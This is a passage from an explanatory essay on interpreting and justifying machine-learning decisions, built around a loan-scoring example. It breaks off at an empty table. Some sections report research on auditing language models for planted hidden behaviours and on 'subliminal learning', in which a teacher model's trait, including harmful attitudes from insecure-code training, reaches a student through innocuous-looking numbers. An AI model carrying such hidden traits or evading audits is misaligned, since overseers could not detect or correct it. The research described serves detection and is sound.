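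The highest rate on this benchmark among these studies comes from *Introspection Adapters* (2026), whose researchers trained models to report what they had learned. Investigators with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that works on internals. (Whether to believe a model's statements about its own reasoning is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

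These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only 7 clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have, so auditors may have failed on some models because there was little to find. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditor working from prompts alone did better on models that more readily mentioned their planted bias (correlation 0.79). A high score may therefore depend as much on how readily the model mentions its bias as on the auditor's skill.

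In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to have harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. To hold the behaviour constant, they used seven training methods that produced each habit about equally often. Tools that read the models' internals still found the habits much more easily after some methods than after others. The method most like ordinary training often produced habits that were harder to find, so success on typical planted flaws may overstate how well the tools work on real ones.

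### What model internals can show

Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected odd responses from language models, many of them to real users' prompts, and changed the prompts to see which changes affected the odd behaviour. They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and one of the changes, and asked it to predict whether that change would make a difference. Opus predicted no better with any of the three activation-reading tools than with the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after considerable effort to get more out of the tools.

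One possible reason the tools do better on planted flaws is that a model trained to keep a secret word has that word in its activations even in unrelated conversations, where an auditor can see that it is out of place. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt itself, like the names "max" and "min". The tools often picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. For changes that altered the behaviour, one tool's descriptions stated the link in only 0.6% of cases.

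This result has limits. The tools could only read the models' internals, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. All three tools also worked from activations, and methods that trace the calculation through the weights might do better. Finally, the test used questions that people can answer without a prediction, by changing the prompt and running it again. Researchers mainly want these tools for questions they cannot check this way, such as whether a model realised that it was being tested but did not mention it. Still, a tool's failure on checkable questions is a reason to trust it less on the others.

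For now, tools that read a model's internals are best at suggesting explanations, which people then have to test by changing something. Their advantage even at this is uncertain. In one published case, a model answered some English prompts in Russian, and a tool traced this to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt but not the reply. Karvonen and colleagues report that Opus could guess this cause, and the causes in the three other published cases they examined, from a description of the behaviour alone.

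Direct access to the weights may not help much either. Liu and Yang gave Astra the weights of two of their neural networks, and its descriptions were barely more accurate than those it had worked out from predictions.

### How complete an understanding has to be

Jacovi and Goldberg think a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never exist. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will be wrong about some inputs, and critics will always be able to find those inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Freiesleben and König take a similar view of studies that trick an explanation method into hiding a model's bias. They argue that each method describes one aspect of a model, and that it is much harder to fool all the methods at once.

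In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) are more worried about the people who receive such explanations. They compare simplified models to Newtonian physics, which engineers can use safely because they know where it breaks down. A layperson who gets a simplified account of a model usually doesn't know where that account breaks down.

More complete descriptions are possible, but they are too long for any doctor to take in at a glance. Astra's descriptions of the stroke models had a median of 128 terms and accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds. A simpler description with 42 terms accounted for 95.9%.

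The pneumonia researchers had good reason to want completeness. They rejected the neural networks because the networks might have flaws they had not found, and no explanation of a single prediction could have reassured them.

How much someone needs to understand a model depends largely on whether they want to show that it has a property or that it lacks one. To show that the new job affected the applicant's result, the lender only has to change one input. To show that its formula has no hidden rule, the lender has to account for every input, which is easy with four numbers. With a large model, it can only search for hidden rules, and finding none is weak evidence that none exist. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and an auditor finds such flaws 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is still about 30%.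 A second audit would lower that chance only if it could catch flaws the first one missed. In Liu and Yang's study, the three audits of each flawed model either all found the flaw or all missed it.

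## Explaining how the model was trained and put together

The loan formula adds 0.45 to an applicant's total for a new job. Testing the formula cannot show why, because the software got that figure from old loans. The explanation has to come from records of those loans and of what the lender's staff did with them.

Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, separates questions about how a system functions from questions about how people designed, tested and governed it. (Mittelstadt uses "transparency" for the design and governance questions, whereas here it means access to how the model works.)

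### What to record, and how an outsider could check it

A developer can write anything in a training account, so each entry needs evidence that somebody else can check.

| Entry | What it should state | What would let an outsider check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and dates | Where the data came from, which period they cover, what the developer removed | A sealed copy of the data that an auditor can open; contracts and download logs |
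| Who is missing | Which people or cases could not appear in the data, and why | An independent total to compare with, such as all loan applications |
| Target | The exact outcome that the model predicts, and what it stands in for | The code that labels each case; a random sample that someone labels again by hand |
| Procedure | The type of model, the settings, and how staff chose between versions | Code that produces the same model from the same data; results for the rejected versions |
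| Later fine-tuning | Each further round of training, with its data and purpose | Saved copies of the model from before and after each round |
| Base model and model-made data | Which model the developer started from, and which models wrote training data | Exact version names; the prompts and filters used to produce the data |
| Retrieval, filters and instructions | What the finished system adds to a request or blocks | A log of the case, and a second run without each part |

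The table of old loans has no rows for applicants the lender refused. An auditor could read every row without noticing this, but would see it immediately by comparing the number of loans with the number of applications.

Checking the procedure is easy for the loan formula. Logistic regression has one best set of weights for a given dataset, so an auditor who refits it should get the lender's four numbers. If the numbers differ, the record is wrong or incomplete. A neural network usually starts from random weights and sees its data in random order, so a second run gives a different model even if the record is perfect. The auditor can only check whether the two models behave alike, and for the largest models even one extra run costs too much.

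The last two rows matter most for systems built around a language model. Suppose the lender also has a chat assistant that wrongly tells a customer that borrowers need two years in their job. The base model may have learned this from other lenders' websites, or the lender may have fine-tuned it on old letters that said so. The software may have retrieved an outdated policy document before answering, or a careless employee may have put the rule in the assistant's instructions. Each cause needs a different repair. The lender may never find the cause unless it saved the documents and instructions for that conversation, so that it can run the request again without each of them.

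### What the choice of target can reveal

In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) argue that developers should publish an algorithm's goal, how they translated that goal into something measurable, and how well the result performs. The translation is easy to overlook because it may take up only one line of what they publish.

A well-known example of a goal badly translated into a prediction target is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied its scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the developers had trained the program to predict how much each patient would cost.

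Sicker patients usually cost more, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick White patients, partly because they had worse access to care. The program therefore gave them lower scores, even though race was not one of its inputs. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

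The program would have passed a calibration check, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same health care costs. A faithful list of its inputs would probably have looked reasonable too. The problem was the target it was trained to predict. When the researchers trained their own models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the target was total cost, and 26.7% if it was the number of active chronic conditions.

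A training account makes this kind of flaw visible, but readers can still miss it. "Total cost" looks harmless until someone asks what it stands in for, and the researchers needed separate data on patients' health to measure the harm. An outsider should therefore ask for both the definition of the target and a second measure of the real goal. Default seems closer to what the lender cares about, but someone still had to define it. If the records count everyone who was ever 90 days late as a defaulter, they include some people who later repaid in full.

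### Documentation, from datasheets to European law

Early proposals for standard documentation were voluntary. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to a fixed list of questions, such as who collected it, why, and what it leaves out. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models, covering a model's intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. Many developers never adopted model cards. An analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, found that only 44.2% of the models there had one (cited in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

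The EU's AI Act now requires documentation for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Regulators can demand the most detail. Under Annex XI, this includes the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for, how the provider obtained and selected its data, and how it looked for biases. Companies that build on the model get less than regulators but more than the public, who get only a summary. For these companies, Annex XII lists the type and origin of the data and how the provider curated them.

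The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what providers must disclose about the data used to train their models. They must name the large public datasets they used and the models that generated synthetic data, if those models are on the market. They must also say whether they trained on users' conversations, and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. A newspaper learns that a provider used its content if its site is on the list, but learns little if it isn't, because the other 90% of domains are not listed.

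In the summary, providers give the amount of text only within very broad ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. For data licensed from rightsholders, they need only say that they have licences and what kind of content these cover, such as text or video. They can also leave out documents that the system retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from them. The Commission accepts, however, that retrieved documents may strongly influence the output.

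The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, access models, require corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Commission's notice says the office will not check work by work whether a provider used particular content.

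Enforcement seems to have led providers to publish summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five in January 2026, none of them for a leading company's newest models. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80, along with 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one.

The tracker also grades summaries for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Apertus, a public Swiss model, gets an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets a C and a D+. A small public project can produce a good summary, so the large companies' poor grades are probably not due to a lack of staff. The graders can judge whether a summary is clear, complete and consistent, but they can't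 check it against the training data to see whether it is true.

None of this applies to the loan formula, which is not a general-purpose model. The Act has separate documentation rules for high-risk uses, including credit scoring, but Massa, Grech and Scicluna note that an amendment has postponed various key requirements until December 2027.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition, from December 2025, and predates EU enforcement. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of which concern how the company acquired and processed its data and what the data contain. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

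The researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies, so the fall is not a like-for-like comparison. Some companies did withdraw information, however. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, which makes good test results hard to interpret.

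Downloadable models are not much better documented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data description that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a detailed list of contents would not be enough, because it doesn't show why developers included some data and left out the rest. For example, companies don't disclose how web crawlers select the pages they collect, and research on crawlers suggests that they can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Orr also warns that documents written afterwards make improvised decisions look planned. A California law in force since January 2026 also requires public summaries of training data, but OpenAI's response mostly lists broad categories, such as public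 internet sources, licensed data and user data. xAI challenged the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. It lost in federal court in March and is appealing.

The reasons for a decision are hard to check afterwards, but records made at the time help. If the lender's staff had discussed whether to leave out some of the old loans, a memo from that discussion would be better evidence than anything they could write now.

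### Retraining without some of the data

Documents can show what went into a model but not which data produced a particular behaviour. The most direct way to find out is to retrain the model without some of the data and compare the results.

The lender's records show that some of the old loans date from a year of mass layoffs. Employers often dismiss their newest staff first, and borrowers who were new in their jobs defaulted unusually often that year. An analyst refits the formula without those loans, holding the other weights fixed, and the weight for a new job drops from 0.45 to 0.05. A new job now multiplies the odds of default by about 1.05 instead of 1.57. With the new weight, the refused applicant's total would have been −3.02 + 1.32 + 0.20 + 0.05 = −1.45, which gives a score of 0.19, and she would have got the loan.

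This is good evidence that most of the 0.45 came from the layoffs. It does not prove that 0.05 is the better weight, because that depends on whether the coming years look more like the ordinary years or the bad one. Only 15% of the 400 past borrowers who were new in their jobs defaulted, which gives some support for the lower weight. With that weight, they would score about 0.19 instead of 0.26, which may still be slightly too high.

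Holding the other weights fixed shows this weight's effect but leaves other errors in place. The 600 borrowers with longer jobs would still score about 0.26, although 32.5% of them defaulted. Before using a new formula, the lender should refit all four numbers and test them on loans not used in the fitting. The applicant might then lose her approval, because raising the constant by only 0.07 would put her back over the cut-off.

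Retraining a large model usually takes too much compute, and one extra run may not be enough because results vary randomly between runs. Someone also has to guess which data to leave out. Removing one loan at a time would have shown almost nothing here, because no single loan had much effect on the weight.

### Estimating influence and matching text

Influence functions estimate the result of retraining without doing it. Koh and Liang (2017) brought them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. If a developer removed one training example, the prediction would change by roughly

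s · H⁻¹ · g

Here g is how fast the model's error on that example changes as each weight changes. H describes how sharply the total error rises as the weights move away from their fitted values, so it measures how strongly the rest of the data constrain them. Multiplying g by the inverse of H estimates how far each weight would shift if the example were removed. Multiplying that by s, the effect of each weight on the prediction, gives the change in the prediction.

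The formula works well for removing one loan from a logistic regression. It is less reliable for removing a whole year of loans, because it assumes a small change. It is even less reliable for neural networks, which usually don't settle at a single best set of weights. H is also far too large to calculate exactly for these networks, since a model with a billion weights would need a table of a billion billion numbers. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the estimates for neural networks often match actual retraining poorly.

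Influence estimates can still suggest what to look for. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied approximate influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It found that a training passage's estimated influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order from the test sentence. This suggests that a model trained on "A is B" may not have learned "B is A". Researchers can test this by training small models on made-up facts.

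Matching text is much simpler. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that searches the trillions of tokens used to train the institute's OLMo models. Within seconds, the tool finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longer and more distinctive ones, and shows the documents that contain them.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, which is sometimes all a person wants to know, but not that the document caused the answer. The model might have learned the same fact from many other pages and written the same sentence without that document. The researchers warn against reading a match as a cause or as support for the answer. The search also misses anything the model learned from a paraphrase or a translation, and it requires the complete training data, which most companies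 won't release.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

All of these methods are easier to use when the data that cause a behaviour look related to it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that data that look unrelated to a behaviour can also cause it.

Researchers told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out every response that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the student said "owl" more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher with no such instruction did not have this effect. In another experiment, the teacher had picked up harmful attitudes from being trained to write insecure code. Students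 trained on its numbers sometimes gave harmful answers too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The likely reason is that the same weights produce both the numbers and the opinions. Training a student to imitate the teacher's numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. This works only if both start from nearly the same weights, and the effect generally disappeared when the two came from different base models. Language models asked to find the hidden trait by examining the numbers could not do so reliably.

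The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in small open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the student model's instructions. In one test, a student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none. The rate before training was 8.9%.

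This makes it less likely that developers accidentally pass on traits whenever they train on another model's output. But the follow-up mostly tested animal preferences in two small models. The original study's strongest and most consistent results came from models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the LoRA explanation applies to it.

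Reading training data can reveal harmful content but cannot show that the data are safe. A training account should record which model generated the data, what instructions and earlier training that model had, and whether it shares a base model with the student. The European template covers part of this by requiring providers to name the models that generated their synthetic data. The account should also include the fine-tuning settings, because training on the same lists of numbers passed on a trait under some settings but not others. Even with this record, the developer still has to test the finished model.

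### Why the training history does not settle one case

A description of how the model was trained is the same for every applicant, so it cannot explain why the lender refused this applicant but would approve her friend, whose debt ratio is 20.

The lender had to put the applicant's details into the formula with both weights to learn that she would have been approved without the layoffs, so the layoffs may only look like an exception. Someone with two years in a job, no missed payments and a debt ratio of 60 would score 0.23 with either weight, and the layoffs would not have affected that refusal.

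How a weight was learned doesn't show whether it is a good reason either. Suppose the lender had learned the 0.45 from ten ordinary years of complete and accurate records. The applicant could still object that she changed jobs for higher pay, or that nobody should lose a loan for recently changing employers. The records would show that new employees had defaulted more often, but not whether the lender should count her job change against her.

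## Justifying an individual prediction

The lender's records show where the 0.45 for a new job came from, but the applicant wants to know whether five months in a job is a good reason to refuse her. Programmers encountered this problem long before machine learning was common, in software with hand-written rules.

### Reasons that never reached the code

In the 1970s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a little too much is poisonous, so the program lowered the dose for patients likely to be sensitive to it. The program could also describe its steps in English, such as setting a reduction factor to 0.75 if the calcium level in a patient's blood was above 10, and to 1.00 otherwise.

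Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, pointed out that the program could not explain why high calcium called for less of the drug. The programmers had used the medical reason to write the rule, but the code didn't include it because the rule worked without it. In the same way, a cook can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder does.

Users asked for such reasons. In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows try the program, and answered their questions himself. When one of them asked why it recommended a temporary reduction, he explained, as the program could not have, that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

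Swartout's system, XPLAIN, generated the dosing program from two stores of medical knowledge. This avoided a risk of the easier remedy, which was to store a written reason beside each rule. A programmer can change a rule and forget to change the text, and the program then gives a reason for something it no longer does.

XPLAIN used two stores of knowledge. One listed causes and effects. For example, high calcium, low potassium and the drug digitalis all make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The other held general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug to a patient who has a condition that can cause the same danger as the drug. XPLAIN searched the list of causes for conditions that fitted this principle, wrote a dosing rule for each, and recorded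 how it had derived the rule. If a doctor asked why the program needed a potassium level, XPLAIN used this record to give the medical reason.

These reasons were only as good as the knowledge people had entered. They explained why the dose should be lower but, in Swartout's sample dialogue, not by how much. Still, listing causes made people work out which reason applied to which factor. The old program had assumed that advanced age and thyroid problems make a patient sensitive to digitalis. Swartout came to think that they mainly slow the removal of the drug through the kidneys, which is a different reason for caution.

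The lender is in a worse position than the programmers at MIT, who had a reason for the calcium rule but left the reason out of the code. Nobody at the lender ever had a reason for the 0.45, so if there is one, someone has to look for it afterwards.

### Narratives built from a model's weights

Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, tried to produce justifications from the fitted model. Their method works on weighted sums and compares two numbers for each input, its effect and its importance. The effect is the input's weight times its value in the case being explained. The importance is the effect one would expect the input to have, calculated as its weight times its average value among past cases with the predicted outcome. An input counts as high on either measure if it belongs to the smallest set of inputs that supplies more than 75%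 of that measure's total.

The method combines the two measures to assign each input a role. An input with a large effect on this prediction is "normal evidence" if its effect is usually large and "exceptional evidence" if it is usually small. "Missing evidence" usually supports this prediction but hardly does so here. "Contrarian evidence" supports the prediction here, although it usually counts against it. Four matching roles cover evidence against the prediction, and the method leaves out inputs that are low on both measures.

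Suppose that past borrowers who defaulted had an average debt ratio of 45 and two missed payments, and that three in ten of them were new in their jobs. The refused applicant's three facts would then have these roles:

| Fact | Points in her case | Average points among defaulters | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio of 44 | 1.32 | 1.35 | Normal evidence |
| Five months in the job | 0.45 | 0.14 | Exceptional evidence |
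| One missed payment | 0.20 | 0.40 | Missing evidence |

Software then turns the roles into sentences. A loan officer who read that the new job was exceptional evidence might usefully ask why it mattered so much, but she would not find the answer in the narrative. Biran and McKeown add background sentences about the inputs, but they take these from Wikipedia by searching for each input's name, and nobody checks that a sentence supports the prediction, so what they call a justification is mostly a readable account of what the model relied on.

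One study tested justification with a betting game. A logistic regression predicted whether the share prices of 487 large American companies would rise over the next ten business days, and 33 people with no special investing experience decided whether to buy each share. People were right 24% of the time when they saw only the prediction, and 32% when they also saw a chart of the main inputs and a written narrative. Their agreement with the model fell from 85% to 81%, and their satisfaction rose from 2.5 to 3.4 out of 5.

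There were 1,948 decisions, four times 487, so each version of the display probably covered the same predictions. If so, the percentages imply that the narrative and chart raised correct acceptances by about 2 percentage points of all decisions and correct rejections by about 6, widening the acceptance gap. Few explanations in the earlier experiments did this.

Every group still made worse decisions than tossing a coin would have. The paper's other figures imply that about 79% of the shares rose, so anyone who bought everything would have been right 79% of the time. The figures are also not quite consistent, because they imply that the model predicted a rise for at most 36% of the shares, while the paper reports that it predicted slightly more rises than falls. At best, the experiment shows that people became somewhat better at rejecting bad predictions.

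### What led to a decision and what supports it

The philosophical distinction between motivating and normative reasons helps identify what the narratives lack. A motivating reason is what led to a decision, good or bad, and a normative reason is a consideration that makes the decision correct. Babic and colleagues give the example of John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the blood service will test it and tell him the result. This explains his donation but does not justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

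Software has no motives, so for a model "motivating reason" can only mean whatever produced the output. The applicant's new job is a motivating reason for the refusal, because without it the formula would have approved her. She disputes that it is also a normative reason. In the earlier example, the employer's impending closure was a normative reason that played no part in the score.

Babic and colleagues think people affected by a decision are owed normative reasons, and they compare this to an appeal in an American court. The appeal judge asks whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound. She does not investigate what moved the trial judge, who may be a former prosecutor sympathetic to the police. In a footnote, they make an exception for a trial judge who took a bribe.

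The exception deserves more than a footnote, because some causes make a decision unacceptable even when there are sound reasons for it. A lender that refused someone because of her religion could not justify the refusal by noticing afterwards that her debts were high. So even on this account, somebody sometimes has to find out what led to the decision.

### The case for justification without transparency

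Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, who needs a kidney and whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue. A feature attribution would not give him a normative reason, because it comes from a technical procedure that does not reflect moral considerations. A justification would cover how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how long he could expect to live with it compared with other patients, and whether the ordering follows rules such as ignoring race.

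Some results are very hard to defend in this way. In one version, the queue has 50 young, healthy Black patients and 50 older White patients in poor health, with the White patients in the first 50 places. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. If the order came from a lottery, the process might justify even this result, though Babic and colleagues think a lottery would usually be the wrong way to allocate kidneys. They do not settle whether a justification should rest on the process, the outcomes or both, and they expect the answer to vary between fields.

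Babic and colleagues do not think every prediction needs a justification. Justifying each trade by a high-speed trading program would make no sense, but a justification seems especially important when a decision allocates something scarce, such as medical care. In cases between these, people might get one on request. Having to give reasons exposes those in power to criticism and makes them stop and think, and it can be a way of respecting somebody who has lost out. Babic and colleagues reject using justifications to placate people.

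In *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu describe how software might supply the reasons for a medical recommendation. One model, too complex to read, makes the recommendation, and another writes a justification for it. Programs already do this for pictures of birds. When one labels a bird a western grebe, for example, the other justifies the label.

Two of the three, Muralidharan and Savulescu, argued in 2026 that such a system would serve every purpose people want transparency for at least as well as transparency does. Their example is Dave, who has late-stage cancer and comes from a culture where food matters a great deal. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years but would spoil his enjoyment of eating, and without that he sees little point in living. His doctor has overlooked this and favours chemotherapy. The model recommends palliative care,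 partly because Dave's ethnic group is correlated with what patients like him want. A faithful explanation would include his ethnicity, which might lead him to reject good advice as prejudice, whereas a justification would be based on how much eating matters to him.

They think most models are like this one. Models rely on proxies, as the hospital program used cost to stand for need, and knowing the proxy does not tell anyone whether the decision is right. They think a borrower who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know whether it meets proper standards, and one who wants a loan next year needs to know what those standards are. They consider it irrelevant how the software reached its recommendation, provided that a person makes the decision and bases it on the stated reasons.

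Savulescu co-wrote both arguments, but they differ on automation. Babic and colleagues hold that people should generally write justifications, not software, because facts alone cannot determine which moral principle should take priority. A model trained on public opinion could learn what most people approve of, but most people have sometimes approved of terrible things, such as slavery.

### Whether a fluent argument is evidence

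The second model may write a justification even when the recommendation is wrong. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that a justification for a wrong decision has to contain a mistake, such as an invented fact or a bad inference, which an expert may notice. People are also better at finding flaws in someone else's argument than at producing a sound one themselves.

The earlier experiments with wrong medical answers and persuasive texts suggest that people often miss such mistakes. A loan officer can catch an invented debt ratio by opening the file, but she is much less likely to notice when an argument with accurate facts leaves out the important one.

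The loan officer can test the software by asking it to justify the opposite decision. If the case for lending to the applicant reads as well as the case for refusing her, the officer can't treat a fluent justification as evidence that the model was right. The facts in the two texts may still be useful, because a debt ratio of 44 counts against a loan to the same degree whichever text mentions it.

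Inconsistent reasons are a harder problem. Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine a bank that refuses Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, and gives as its reason that his score is below 720. The bank normally refuses similar White applicants only if they score below 660. Either limit would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so each refusal letter looks fine on its own. They agree that this is unjust, but say the remedy is to compare the stated reasons across many cases, which requires no access to the model.

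That works if the letters give numbers. If they refer to "overall circumstances", an auditor can compare only the outcomes, and finding a rule that way can take a long time. The red sports car penalty was a rule of this kind, and anyone could have found it quickly by reading the program or by rerunning it with a different car. Transparency is not the only way to discover an unacceptable rule, but it is often far quicker, so it is still useful for finding rules that are hard to detect from justifications alone.

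### Whether reliability does all the work

A different objection is that only a model's record, not the reasons it gives, provides grounds to accept its output. Muralidharan and Savulescu illustrate this with two algorithms. Algorithm A is right 99% of the time but gives no reasons, while Algorithm B is right 80% of the time and gives an argument for each answer. If they disagree, it seems clear that one should accept A's answer.

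When A and B disagree, one should usually accept A's answer, even if B argues well for its own. If the question has two possible answers and the algorithms make their mistakes independently, A is right in about 96% of their disagreements, or odds of about 25 to 1. B's argument outweighs those odds only if B is more than 25 times as likely to produce that kind of argument when it is right as when it is wrong. Good prose is much weaker evidence than that. But if B points out that A's answer relies on another patient's blood test, and the doctor confirms it, those odds no longer apply.

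This reply holds because a record describes a large group of cases, and a fact about the case at hand can show that it is an exception. People also reasonably want more than a record. Muralidharan and Savulescu point out that a prisoner refused parole would not be satisfied to hear that the psychiatrist is usually right. He would want to know how it could be true that he is still dangerous.

### Whether a justification needs facts about the model

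Loi and colleagues disagree that the model's design is irrelevant. They argue that people can judge whether a decision is justified only if they have the design information that developers should publish, and proof that the model's owner applies the design consistently. If the design is justified and the owner applies it consistently, then every resulting decision is justified, including the refusal of a loan to someone who would have repaid it. They take this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that when just institutions are run impartially, the resulting distribution is just.

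This is the best defence a lender can offer someone it refused by mistake, since no lender can predict every default. But the defence depends on the formula performing acceptably, and this formula is badly wrong about people new in their jobs. The lender cannot use the defence against the applicant until it has corrected the formula.

Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that the person who makes the final decision can be responsible for it only if she has an explanation of the system's recommendation. Their example is a case in which she and the system disagree. Muralidharan and Savulescu would answer that a doctor can take responsibility for reasons that she has examined and accepts, whatever produced the recommendation.

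People normally explain decisions by what someone believed and wanted. For example, a judge might give a light sentence because she believes the offender is sorry and wants to rehabilitate him. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that an explanation in roughly this form is often enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified, even if it leaves out most of the calculation. But Zerilli also requires the explanation to track how the system behaves, which rules out any explanation that would have been the same whatever the system did.

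Who is right depends on whether the score is one of the reasons for the decision. If the loan officer refuses someone because his employer is about to close, she can defend that decision without mentioning the formula. But the applicant's refusal rests on the claim that the risk is above 20%, which nobody could see just by looking at a debt ratio of 44, one missed payment and five months in a job. That claim comes from the formula, so both the claim and the facts about the formula that make it believable are premises of the justification. Loi and colleagues are right about decisions of this kind, which include most decisions based on a credit score.

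### Four steps, applied to the refusal

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, which also uses credit scoring as its example, describes what a justification should contain. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) expects the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them that both the applicant and a supervisory body can follow. With the objections above taken into account, this becomes a procedure:

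1. State the standard precisely enough to apply it to everyone, before checking whether this person meets it.
2. Show that true facts about the case meet the standard. If the argument relies on a score, include the evidence that the score is accurate for people like this one.
3. Look for defeating facts, which either outweigh the supporting facts or show that one of them is not a reason after all.
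4. Let the affected person answer, and change the decision if the answer is good.

The lender's 20% cut-off is clear enough to serve as the standard. "We lend responsibly" is too vague because it could support either decision.

Two of the three facts about the applicant are sensible reasons for caution. Debts at 44% leave less of her income for new repayments, and a missed payment is direct but slight evidence about whether she pays on time. But these two reasons alone are not enough for a refusal, since she would have scored only 0.18 without the points for her new job.

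The refusal therefore depends on the third fact, but the search for defeating facts undermined it as a reason. Most of the 0.45 came from the year of layoffs, and new employees defaulted less often than other borrowers with similar scores. The lender has no good reason for a penalty of this size, although a person or a language model could easily suggest why new employees might be risky.

An explanation of the formula alone would not have shown this. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes four levels at which someone can contest a decision. The highest level is the claim that the decision is wrong about the case itself, as when a university punishes a student who did not cheat. The paper argues that explanations of a model, even combined with human intuition, support challenges only at the two lowest levels, and that higher ones need other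 evidence, such as equally good models that disagree about the case. The applicant could argue that her refusal came from an arbitrary choice between two formulas if the one without the layoff year, which gives her 0.19, proved as accurate as the original on loans not used in the fitting.

### Which past borrowers are people like her

The lender might drop the formula and defend the refusal by pointing to what happened to similar borrowers. Whether that justifies the refusal depends on which borrowers the lender counts as similar. Everyone in the following table had a score near 0.26.

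| Comparison group | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate | 95% interval | Compared with the 20% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
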